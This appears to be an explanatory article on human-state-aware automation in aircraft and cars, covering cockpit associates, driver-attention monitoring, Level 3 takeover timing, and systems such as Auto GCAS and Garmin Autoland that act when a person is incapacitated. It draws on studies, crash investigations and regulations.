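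The software detected that two of the checklist's three items were unfinished. It inferred from the pilot's gaze and control movements that he was flying the take-off and locating the helicopter on the map at the same time. Both tasks relied heavily on spatial vision, so it classified the situation as overload. A reminder would have added another task, and the danger was high, so the software took over the configuration task by switching it from manual to automatic. The pilot rated the support, the timing and the fit with the situation at 6 out of 7, and the clarity of the system's strategy at 5.

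The pilot might not have had time to act on a conventional reminder on the display. However, a simpler machine with no estimate of workload could have switched on the warfare system after every take-off in a threatened area. The episode therefore shows that the associate can choose suitable help, but not that this help depended on knowing the pilot's state. A stronger argument for the associate is that it intervened in 37 types of task during the trial, and designers would struggle to write a separate automatic rule for every situation in which a crew might neglect one of them.

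### What the pilots thought

Seven experienced military pilots, with an average of about 3,900 flying hours, formed four crews, with one pilot serving in two of them. After about two days of training, they flew missions over three days, averaging 46 minutes each. The researchers filled the missions with sudden threats and changes of objective to provoke mistakes, because trained crews rarely make them under normal conditions.

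Brand and Schulte examined 45 interventions in detail with the crews.

| Pilots' judgement | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| The type of help suited the situation | 93% |
| The intervention was useful | 87% |
| The pilot felt supported | 84% |
| The type of help was clear to the pilot | 78% |
| The timing was appropriate | 78% |
| The system did not help enough | 14% |
| The system took away too much work | 11% |

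The researchers also report that the associate prevented the total loss of the simulated helicopter several times, for example by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. But no crew flew without the associate, so we cannot tell how often the pilots would have corrected these mistakes themselves. The 45 interventions also involved only seven people, so one enthusiastic pilot could have raised several of the scores.

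Pilots' approval is also an unreliable guide to whether a system improves their decisions. In a separate helicopter experiment, eight pilots navigated with a basic display, a display that suggested a route, or one that showed the range of possible routes. They preferred the display that suggested a route, but with it they found the best solution in only six of 16 unusual situations, compared with 14 of 16 with each of the other two.

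Some interventions confused the helicopter crews. Occasionally, a pilot and the associate began the same task at the same moment, and the pilot then had to work out what had happened. Pilots also found it hard to predict when the associate would act. *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent* (Brand, Ebersoldt and colleagues, 2018) tested a version whose behaviour was easier to follow, and found that this improved situation awareness.

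### Why so few have entered service

By 2006, according to Miller and Dorneich, more than 15 major programmes in at least five countries had spent an estimated $240 million or more on associates. They wrote that parts of the technology were going into the F-22 fighter, but the largest deployment they identified was Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paper clip that offered help with documents.

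Pilots' reluctance to give up control seems to have been one obstacle. A cockpit assistant can save work only by doing something the pilot would otherwise control, and pilots often refused to use one in realistic conditions unless they could override it. Companies also often built the parts separately and combined them at the end, which rarely worked because a good plan is useless if the display presents it at the wrong time. The interface usually received 5% or less of the development effort, although it was the only part pilots dealt with directly.

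Brand and Schulte say they tested their cockpit assistant in a simulator because installing it in a real aircraft would have been very expensive, or impossible under the certification rules. After more than two decades, the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, on its page *Operator/Pilot Assistance*, still presents this work as research.

Pilots' reluctance does not seem to be the only obstacle to adopting associates, because pilots who tried them mostly liked them and the Army's version let crews correct it. Cost and approval are probably larger obstacles, especially since the trials have not shown how much an associate improves on a good conventional cockpit. Military priorities may also have changed. When the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate ended, Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program* reported that the project's results would go to a Boeing programme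 for unmanned combat aircraft.

### Narrower assistants and language models

Several newer projects have a narrower aim. The Flight Eye Tracking Assistant, for example, compares a pilot's gaze with recordings of 16 experienced airline pilots. If the pilot goes too long without looking at the airspeed, a voice says "check speed". Causse and colleagues report that in a simulator test with five pilots, the alerts drew attention to the neglected instruments but had mixed effects on flying. In easier landings, the alerts slightly increased workload and speed errors. Schwerd and Schulte later greatly reduced needless alerts by also checking whether the flight data gave any reason for concern.

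An assistant developed in HARVIS, a European project, helps pilots decide whether to abandon an unstable approach and go around for another attempt. Seven professional pilots flew simulated approaches with and without it. With the assistant, their decisions were significantly more accurate and timely, but their workload did not fall significantly. This direct comparison is better evidence than most cockpit assistants have. Part of the benefit may come from monitoring the aircraft, which a conventional warning system could also do.

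The Cognitive Shadow learns how pilots make a particular decision and alerts them when their choice differs from its prediction. With data from three experienced pilots, it predicted individual decisions with about 89% accuracy. It can therefore detect when a pilot decides differently than usual, but if a pilot habitually continues bad approaches, it would learn to predict that choice and give no alert.

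FOCUS is designed to help a startled pilot. It pulses the cockpit lights to guide slow breathing, taps the pilot's wrist in the rhythm of a calm heartbeat, and highlights instruments the pilot may have missed. Five pilots who tried it in a simulator gave positive feedback. The system cannot yet detect automatically when a pilot is startled.

Researchers have also begun to use large language models in these assistants. AdaptiveCoPilot (Wen and colleagues, 2025) estimates a pilot's workload with fNIRS, the near-infrared brain measurement. When the workload changes, a language model can adapt the guidance for preflight procedures by switching between pictures, sound and text, or by changing how much information it gives. The model follows rules that the researchers developed with three expert pilots.

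Eight licensed pilots tried three versions of the assistant in a virtual-reality cockpit: one that adapted its guidance to their estimated workload, one that varied the guidance at random, and a baseline. Causse and colleagues report that pilots using the adaptive version finished faster and spent more time in the range of mental load that the researchers considered best. Including the random version makes this a fairer test of the workload estimate than most earlier trials.

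Preflight checks are also a low-risk place to start because the aircraft is on the ground, the steps are known in advance, and the delay in the fNIRS signal does little harm. During an emergency in flight, the same delay could make the guidance late, and a fluent but wrong instruction from the language model could be dangerous. The published comparison covers speed and mental load, but a cockpit version would also need tests of how often the model gives wrong instructions and whether busy pilots notice them.

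## Keeping a supervising driver attentive and handing control back

Cars on sale assess the driver's state much more crudely than the cockpit associates assess a pilot's. A Level 2 car checks whether the driver is watching the road, and warns the driver or slows down if not. A Level 3 car lets the driver look away, but has to check that the driver can take over when asked.

### Hands or eyes

Early Level 2 systems mostly inferred attention from the steering wheel. Tesla's Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed, measured the torque from the driver's hands. In 2016, a driver died in Williston, Florida, in the first fatal crash with partial automation that US investigators examined. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected torque for a total of 25 seconds, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation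 Mode* (2026). The driver may have held the wheel lightly for longer, which a torque sensor cannot detect.

General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways while a camera on the steering column tracks their head and eyes. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared the Level 2 systems of seven brands from around 2017. Of these, only Super Cruise used a camera to judge attention, and Infiniti's system did not seem to react to inattention.

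Ford's BlueCruise checks both steering torque and gaze in its hands-on mode, and shows a reminder after 15 seconds without torque. Its hands-free mode works only on mapped motorways at up to 80 mph (129 km/h), and relies on the camera once the driver switches it on. Tesla added camera monitoring in 2021. It also sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), which changes lanes and obeys traffic lights but is still a Level 2 system. Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that many owners say they can take them off for long periods.

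A camera measures something closer to attention than a hand check does, although drivers have found ways to defeat both.

### From reminder to lockout

When a system detects inattention, it usually starts with a mild reminder and makes each further step harder to ignore. Cabrall and colleagues worked out the steps Autopilot used at the time from videos posted by owners, so their timings are approximate. Tesla has since changed the sequence.

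| Time after the first written reminder | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The edge of the instrument display pulsed white, faster and faster. |
| 15 seconds | It beeped twice. |
| 25 seconds | It beeped four times. |
| 30 seconds | It beeped continuously, slowed down gradually and made automatic steering unavailable for the rest of the drive. |
| 37 seconds | It turned on the hazard lights. |

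A driver looking at a phone would probably have missed the first two signals, because they appeared only on the display. At 30 metres per second, the car would have travelled 450 metres between the written reminder and the first beep.

BlueCruise responds sooner, showing a warning and sounding a chime after the driver has looked away from the road for five seconds. If the driver is looking at the instrument display, it shows the warning there and adds the chime three seconds later. If the driver still does not look up, it gives a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel. Finally, the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane markings. Super Cruise works similarly, with a light bar on the steering wheel that flashes green and then red, a sound or a vibrating seat, a spoken warning and finally a stop.

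Sounds and vibrations can alert a driver who is looking elsewhere, and braking protects one who does not respond at all. A lockout gives an awake driver a reason to respond before the last step, but it also means that a driver who has just shown poor attention must drive without help.

### What drivers learn from reminders

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, lent a Tesla Model 3 to 14 people for a month each. They drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 reminders to hold the wheel, about one every 3.2 miles. Roughly half the reminders came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel.

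Over the month, first reminders became about a quarter more frequent, while escalations to stronger warnings fell by almost two-thirds. The drivers had learned to respond quickly, but they did not hold the wheel more consistently. A fall in escalations is therefore poor evidence that a reminder system keeps people attentive. The study included only 14 drivers and used a torque sensor, so it is unclear from these results whether people adapt to camera-based warnings in the same way.

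Drivers' beliefs about the system matter too. In an IIHS survey that the NTSB cites, which covered three makes of Level 2 car, 12% to 52% of owners were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, depending on the make. Owners of all three makes said that, compared with driving by hand, they were more likely to do other things while the system was on and thought it safer to do so.

### Two crashes with camera monitoring

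On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph (120 km/h). The Honda's driver died. The NTSB recovered data on the Ford driver's gaze for the last five seconds before the crash. He looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and looked back at the road after each glance, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The screen was probably showing directions to a charging station.

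The car gave no warning during those five seconds and classified the driver as attentive with medium to high confidence. A 0.2-second glance at the road was normally enough to reset the five-second timer. The system had warned him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB calculated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

Eight days later, another Mach-E in the same mode hit two stationary cars in a roadworks zone in Philadelphia at about 72 mph (116 km/h), where the limit was 45 mph. Both of their drivers died. Alcohol had impaired the Ford's driver, and cannabis may have made this worse, but the camera could not detect impairment. It recorded her looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds. However, an image from two seconds before impact showed a rectangular object in her hand, probably a phone. Investigators recreated the position in a similar car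 and found that if a phone was in the driver's line of sight to the road, the software classed looking at it as looking at the road.

The NTSB compared Ford's design with the criteria that Euro NCAP sets for its top ratings.

| Behaviour | BlueCruise in the two cars | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
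| Look at the road that resets the clock | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone use | Not detected | Detected, including with the phone high on the steering wheel |

The San Antonio driver far exceeded Euro NCAP's limit for repeated glances, so a system built to enforce that limit should have detected the pattern. Another alert might not have prevented the crash, because he had looked up after the alert 8 seconds before impact and then gone back to the screen. BlueCruise treated the brief look as a recovery. It could instead have treated a second alert within half a minute as evidence that alerts were not working, and slowed the car.

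Slowing down would also have helped the sensors. Ford designed the cruise control not to brake for stationary vehicles above 65 mph (105 km/h), because at long range it may mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake unnecessarily. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect current automatic emergency braking to react to a stationary car when the approaching vehicle is travelling at high speed in the dark. In San Antonio, the driver was therefore the only dependable safeguard. The 65 mph limit applies whether or not the driver is watching. A state-aware version could hold the car below that speed when the driver keeps looking away, so the cruise control could at least respond if it recognised the obstacle.

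### What the US agencies have done

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order recalls and write rules for cars, whereas the NTSB investigates crashes and can only recommend changes. NHTSA's largest investigation of driver attention, into Tesla, examined 956 crashes and concluded that drivers "were not sufficiently engaged in the driving task", as quoted in The Verge Today's *Tesla autopilot fsd nhtsa investigation report crash death*. It also found that Tesla's technology did not do enough to keep their attention on the road. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's attention checks through a software update. In April 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate.

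NHTSA's more recent investigations focus on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). One began in October 2024 and concerns roads where fog, glare or dust reduces visibility. According to Strong, in *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla’s Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes*, the agency is examining whether FSD can detect that its cameras are no longer working well and "alert the driver with sufficient time to respond". In a record of the case, NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgrades the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. By March 2026, the case covered 3.2 million cars. A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, covers more than 50 reports of traffic violations with FSD.

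In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US transport secretary what NHTSA was doing about Tesla drivers who fall asleep. CNA reports that he cited 43 videos collected by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026, which appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. The videos suggest that the safeguards sometimes fail, but they don't show how often, because people are unlikely to post videos of drivers being woken by an alarm.

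The NTSB's March 2026 report on the two Ford crashes recommended that NHTSA require driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. It said the monitoring should count repeated short glances, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and issue alerts early enough to limit how long drivers look away from the road. The NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active, and stop drivers from setting speeds far above the limit.

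The NTSB asked for monitoring standards in 2020, but SAE International did not respond, and NHTSA was still doing research in late 2025. Ford said it would seriously consider the new recommendations, and NHTSA had three open investigations of BlueCruise, according to Shepardson of Reuters.

### Ratings and UN Regulation 171

IIHS published its first ratings of safeguards for partial automation in March 2024. It tested whether each system monitors both gaze and hands, how fast its alerts escalate, and whether it slows the car and locks out a driver who does not respond. It also checked whether the system could be used with the driver's seat belt undone or emergency braking switched off. Of 14 systems, it rated one acceptable (Lexus Teammate), two marginal (Super Cruise and a version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist) and 11 poor, including BlueCruise, Autopilot and FSD.

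Ratings put pressure on manufacturers through buyers, while UN Regulation 171 sets conditions for approval. The regulation has been in force since September 2024 and applies to Level 2 systems in countries that use UN vehicle rules, including EU countries but not the United States. The system must monitor whether the driver's hands and eyes are engaged. If they are not, it must prompt the driver to hold the wheel or look at the road, then make the prompt more urgent, and then instruct the driver to take direct control. If the driver still does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe stop.

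A driver who repeatedly fails to respond cannot use the system again until the vehicle is restarted. Manufacturers must report safety problems that occur in use and must not overstate what the system can do. The original rules required hands on the wheel, but later amendments made hands-free driving on motorways possible.

The regulation therefore legally requires several things that the NTSB wants in the United States. Like the EU's separate rule on distraction warnings, it mainly specifies what a system must do when it detects inattention. It does not require evidence that cars with the system crash less.

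### Is there evidence from crashes?

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of driver monitoring on crash rates in cars with Level 2 systems (partial automation). The closest evidence is an IIHS comparison of cars with Level 2 systems (2017 to 2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013 to 2017 BMWs) and the same or similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. After allowing for factors such as headlight quality, IIHS did not find a lower crash rate in the Level 2 cars.

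That result suggests that partial automation is mainly a convenience. But the study did not vary the monitoring, so it does not show whether a camera would have made those cars safer, or whether cars with good monitoring would be safer than the same cars without automation.

Crash reports cannot settle the question either, because a manufacturer that hears about few crashes will look safe however badly its driver monitoring works. Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was active within the previous 30 seconds. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, while most other manufacturers had reported fewer than 32 each. Tesla learned of most of its cases from data its cars transmit automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum.

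Even complete reports would need data on the miles driven, the types of road and the age of the cars. Tesla publishes its own comparisons, but a letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cites a Reuters investigation that found the analysis behind them weak and misleading.

A software update that tightens the monitoring in cars already on the road would be a useful natural experiment. Researchers could compare crashes per mile before and after the update, using similar cars that did not get it as a control group. They would have to include miles driven by hand, because annoyed drivers might use the automation less. Until someone does this study, the case for monitoring rests on its effects on where drivers look, and on individual crashes, like the one in San Antonio, where a better monitor might have helped.

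### Relying less on the monitor

The NTSB considers designing cars to keep people involved in the driving a stronger approach. One method is to let the driver adjust the steering without switching the system off. The car then follows the lane less precisely, and the driver can feel that the steering needs correcting. The NTSB cites research in which this improved engagement, as supporters of shared control would expect. This method works only if drivers keep their hands on the wheel, so it is incompatible with the hands-free driving that manufacturers advertise.

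Another option is to avoid having the driver supervise at all. Cabrall and colleagues reviewed influential research on keeping people attentive to automation and found that fewer than about 5% of the studies recommended this. Level 3 automation removes the need to supervise for part of a journey, but the handover at the end of that part then becomes the critical moment.

### What happens after a takeover request

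A successful takeover has several stages:

1. The car issues the request, usually with a sound and a message.
2. The driver looks up from what he or she was doing.
3. The driver puts down anything in the way and takes hold of the wheel.
4. The driver brakes, steers or presses a button, which is the first input.
5. The driver gains stable control, with steady steering and an accurate idea of the surrounding traffic.

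Most studies define takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first input. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took longer when holding a device or doing a visual task, and less time when the situation was urgent or they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

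Because of the practice effect, laboratory averages are probably too optimistic for a driver who has not had to take over in months. An average of under three seconds also mostly describes drivers who have to hurry. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers who could take over in their own time took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

### Why a fast response can be a bad one

Grabbing the wheel or pressing the brake takes little thought, but choosing the right action requires knowing what is in the next lane and how fast it is approaching. A driver who acts before checking may respond in one second and steer into another car. Gold and colleagues (2013) compared requests to take over made five and seven seconds before an obstacle. Drivers given less time decided sooner but generally took over less well.

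Drivers take much longer to regain stable control than to make their first input. Merat and colleagues (2014) found in a simulator that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off before their steering settled. A test that measured only the time to the first input would have missed most of that period.

Zhou, Chai and colleagues compare speed and quality more directly in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*. Thirty-two people followed another car through a simulated town at 30 to 50 km/h. When the automation failed, they had to either take over completely or share control with software based on an experienced driver's recorded drive. Under shared control, the driver and the software each contributed half of the car's inputs. The car ahead braked hard either at the moment of the takeover request or one second later.

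Drivers generally took longer to brake with shared control than when they took over completely, but their smallest time to collision was significantly larger. If the researchers had measured only reaction time, they would have concluded that shared control was worse. In the more urgent scenario, shared control increased the smallest time to collision by more than 0.2 seconds for 26 of the 32 drivers. It decreased by more than 0.2 seconds for one driver, although he reacted 0.8 seconds faster with shared control. He braked less effectively and reported a much higher workload.

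The improvement may come from the software's half of the braking. Some drivers still crashed with shared control in the urgent scenario. The 50-50 split was fixed regardless of the driver's state. The participants also had to monitor the road while the automation was on, so they were closer to Level 2 supervisors than to Level 3 drivers who had been watching a film.

### The minimum time in UN Regulation 157

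UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, including three safeguards for handing control back to the driver. It came into force in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

The first is a continuous check that the driver is available, which allows the driver to read but not sleep. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must have detected at least two separate signs that the driver is awake within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it hasn't, the car gives a warning, and if the driver does not react within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

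The second safeguard is giving the driver time to take over. After a takeover request, the car normally keeps driving for at least 10 seconds before it starts its fallback, and the warnings must become stronger within the first 4 seconds. For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it even if the driver does nothing. If the driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the car can hand over control once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver can also take over by steering firmly against the system.

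If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately. The same manoeuvre is used when a driver has become ill, although stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous.

The regulation's 10-second minimum for drivers to respond is well above the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' review, but far below the 35 to 40 seconds that drivers needed to steer steadily, so it does not guarantee good driving afterwards. The regulation only partly accounts for the driver's state. The driver's condition can trigger a takeover request, but the minimum is the same whether the driver is looking out of the window or has a laptop on their knees.

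### Should the driver's state set the lead time?

A car could instead estimate how long this driver needs to take over and issue the request that far in advance. Suppose a driver looking out of the window needs 5 seconds to take over safely and a driver using a laptop needs 15. If the car has to hand over at a motorway exit, it can easily give the second driver more time, because the map shows the exit minutes ahead.

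An unexpected obstacle is harder to handle. If the sensors detect it 240 metres away and the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, only 8 seconds remain, whatever the driver is doing. The car could prepare by driving more slowly while the driver uses the laptop. At 16 metres per second, the same 240 metres would give 15 seconds. For unexpected obstacles, the driver's state is more useful for setting the speed, or for limiting what the driver may do, than for timing the request to take over.

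Software can predict some differences between drivers. In *DeepTake* (2021), Pakdamanian and colleagues trained a neural network on the gaze, heart rate, skin conductance and current activity of drivers in a simulator. The network was 96% accurate at predicting whether drivers would take over, 93% accurate at sorting their takeover times into categories and 83% accurate at classifying the quality of the takeover. Quality, which matters most for safety, was the hardest to predict. The network made these predictions from recorded data, so they don't show that adjusting the lead time would have improved the takeovers.

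Few experiments compare fixed timing with timing based on the driver. In one of the clearest, by Merat and colleagues, the automation switched off either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time. From about 10 seconds after the automation switched off, drivers steered more steadily when the timing was regular. Their gaze was also more stable and more often on the road ahead.

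Merat and colleagues' result does not rule out a lead time based on the driver's state, because their experiment handed over control at the worst moment, when the driver was distracted. A better test would give every driver the same minimum warning, add time only for those absorbed in something else, and compare this with a longer fixed lead time for everyone, since any benefit might come from the extra seconds alone. The result does show that people take over better when they can predict the handover, so a system that varies the lead time would have to make up for being less predictable.

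### Level 3 cars on the market

Few people have been able to use a Level 3 car. Honda leased 100 Legend saloons with a traffic-jam system in Japan from 2021 and then ended production of the model. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, for the S-Class and the electric EQS. It worked at up to 60 km/h and later up to 95 km/h, and Mercedes also offered it in California and Nevada. BMW introduced a system for the 7 Series in 2024 that worked at up to 60 km/h.

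Mercedes left its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, out of the revised S-Class in early 2026, after weak demand and high costs. Press reports around then said that BMW would drop its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series. By spring 2026, private buyers in Europe and the United States therefore had little or no choice of a new Level 3 car. Both manufacturers have put more effort into advanced Level 2 systems. In December 2025, the Chinese government approved two Level 3 models, from Changan and Arcfox, but only for trials by selected operators on certain roads.

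## Taking over when the pilot or driver cannot act

A pilot who has blacked out or a driver who has had a stroke cannot respond to a takeover request, so the automation has to fly, land or stop the vehicle without help. Some fighters, light aircraft and cars already have systems that do this, and some of these systems use no information about the person's condition.

### Waiting until the last moment

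The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the F-16 carries, does not measure the pilot at all. It repeats a short calculation throughout the flight:

1. From the aircraft's position, height and motion, the software predicts the path of a recovery that began immediately.
2. It compares this path with a terrain map stored on board.
3. If the path clears the ground, the system does nothing.
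4. At the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile, as Air Force Reserve Command describes it, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground.

The pilot then gets control back. Because the trigger is a predicted path, the time margin is not a fixed number of seconds. It depends on the speed, the steepness of the dive and how hard the aircraft can pull up. Leaving out the time needed to roll upright, the height lost in the recovery is roughly:

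height lost = speed² × (1 − cos of dive angle) ÷ (9.8 × (g-load − 1))

An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 210 metres in a 5 g recovery and about 850 metres in a 2 g recovery. Because the aircraft descends 125 metres every second, a system that uses the 5 g recovery can wait about five seconds longer before taking over. By then, a pilot who was aware of the danger would almost certainly have pulled up.

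Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force account, lists the system's three requirements in order of priority. First, it must do no harm, which includes not exceeding the limits of the aircraft or pilot. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, weapons use or close formation. Preventing collisions comes third, because a pilot who had to fight the system on ordinary missions would switch it off and lose its protection.

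Shapiro also describes the rescue of a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet. With less than four seconds to impact, the system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up. The same calculation worked for a conscious pilot in the system's first save. He was diving to fire at a ground target, and the aircraft recovered just over 500 feet above the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

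The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and Hobbs and Li also give 13 pilots. Neither organisation gives an end date for its total. Deciding what counts as a save also takes judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports on three incidents with the F-22, which has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center considers all three to be saves, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one.

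Even the lower total is strong evidence for this field, because it comes from real flights in which the aircraft was seconds from hitting the ground. The Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### Why timing can replace sensing

Since the late 1980s, British researchers had considered a different approach, a "safety net" that would detect when a fighter pilot was losing consciousness or had become disoriented, and take control until the pilot recovered. Taylor, Brown and Dickson recall in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* that pilots cautiously accepted the idea but worried about its reliability, and that overriding the pilot "proved hard to sell". By 2002, automatic collision avoidance had reached operational aircraft, but the researchers still lacked a sufficiently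 reliable way to detect incapacity.

Ten seconds before impact, a diving pilot may be unconscious or about to pull up, and only information about the pilot could distinguish the two. Auto GCAS avoids this problem by waiting until the last moment at which recovery is still possible, when it has to act in either case.

This works because the machine can detect the danger from its own data, the right manoeuvre is the same whatever is wrong with the pilot, and the manoeuvre still succeeds when it starts very late. If any of these conditions fails, the machine cannot take the pilot's place. An unconscious pilot in level flight at high altitude is in no danger from the ground for hours, so the system would do nothing. It also cannot land the aircraft, so if the pilot did not wake up, it could keep pulling the aircraft up only until the fuel ran out.

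A less agile aircraft has to begin its recovery earlier, which makes unnecessary activations more likely. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) examines a version for small private aircraft, whose autopilots generally command less than 2 g. To reduce this problem, the software can choose between several escape paths. If the aircraft can still turn away along a valley, the software does not have to intervene as soon as the ridge ahead becomes too high to clear.

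Their company, Blackbird Aerospace, flew an experimental version 53 times, totaling 61.3 hours, which is too little flying to establish how often a rare fault would occur. The system avoided terrain in recreations of real accidents and rarely activated needlessly, but the flights exposed critical deficiencies in the software. LeClair and colleagues also want pilots to be able to disconnect the system immediately, since a wrong activation near the ground could cause the kind of crash it is meant to prevent.

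### Landing with nobody at the controls

Garmin's Autoland is for when the aircraft is flying normally but nobody on board can land it, a situation that ground collision avoidance cannot resolve. A pilot or passenger can activate it with a single button. The Air Current reports that Autoland also activates automatically in some cases, including after sustained use of Emergency Descent Mode, which takes the aircraft down to thicker air when cabin pressure is abnormally low.

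A passenger who sees the pilot slumped over the controls detects incapacity better than any sensor now in a light aircraft. The automatic trigger responds to low cabin pressure, which can disable everyone on board and leave nobody able to press the button. It detects a likely cause of incapacity but does not check whether the pilot is incapacitated. Prolonged inactivity by the pilot would be more direct evidence, but it is ambiguous when the autopilot is flying, because an alert pilot may not need to touch anything for a long time.

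Once active, Autoland finds a nearby airport, sends automated messages to air traffic control, steers around obstacles and lands. About 1,700 aircraft have it, according to RTTNews' *Garmin Autoland Makes First Real World Emergency Landing After In Flight Crisis*.

Garmin Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, when it rapidly lost cabin pressure. AIN (2026) reports that the pilots put on their oxygen masks and that Autoland engaged automatically when the cabin altitude, a measure of how thin the air inside is, exceeded safe levels. Neither pilot was incapacitated, according to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025), but they left Autoland engaged as a precaution, and it landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

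The automated messages nevertheless reported pilot incapacitation to controllers, which the operator later explained was part of the system's normal alerts. If the system had estimated the crew's state, it could have given controllers the useful information that two people were still responding. The landing did not require such an estimate. The pilots had several minutes in which they could have switched Autoland off, so its mistake about them did little harm. The event shows that Autoland can land an aircraft in a real emergency, but it did not test whether the system would detect a pilot who had collapsed in a cabin at normal pressure.

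### Stopping a car or a coach

Stopping a car is much simpler than landing an aircraft, so emergency stop functions can act after the driver has been unresponsive for only seconds. They take over when the driver does not respond to the escalating reminders of partial automation. Volkswagen's Emergency Assist, for example, tries to rouse the driver with sounds and a jolt of the brakes, then turns on the hazard lights and stops the car. Later versions move to the slow lane first if traffic allows. Under UN Regulation 79, which covers steering, this is a risk mitigation function, and the car may steer itself to a safer stopping place once it has confirmed that the driver is unresponsive.

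Repeated alarms are a simple way to test whether someone can drive. Suppose that for every driver who has collapsed, 999 others set off the initial warning because they have looked away or loosened their grip. If each further warning gets a response from 90% of the remaining drivers who can still drive, about one of the 999 will not have responded after three further warnings, and the chance that an unresponsive driver has collapsed is about 50%. After five, it is about 99%. These figures assume that someone who ignores one warning is no more likely to ignore the next, which is optimistic. But a driver who sleeps through five further warnings also needs the car to stop, so it makes little difference if the system cannot distinguish sleep from a stroke.

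Each warning also takes time. Five warnings at four-second intervals take 20 seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second travels 600 metres. That may be safe if the car can steer itself, but a car without automatic steering may leave the road within two or three seconds. Detecting on camera that the driver is slumping sideways could justify skipping most of the warnings, so information about the person is more useful in a car than in the F-16.

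Designers usually let the driver override an intervention with the accelerator or steering wheel, but a driver having a seizure may press the accelerator to the floor. The software should then treat that input as a disturbance, so it has to distinguish this case from a healthy driver accelerating to get out of danger.

Coaches carry more people who can notice a problem, and in 2018 Hino introduced a system in Japan that lets the driver or passengers stop the coach with an emergency button. As with Autoland, a person rather than a sensor judges when the system is needed. The driver can cancel the stop if a passenger presses the button by mistake.

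Stopping in a motorway lane is still risky, because the car could become an obstacle like the stationary Honda in the San Antonio crash. Moving to the hard shoulder reduces this risk but requires sensors that can check the lanes beside and behind the car. No published crash statistics seem to isolate the effect of these functions, although the argument for them is strong when the alternative is a moving car with nobody in control.

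### One pilot awake in an airliner

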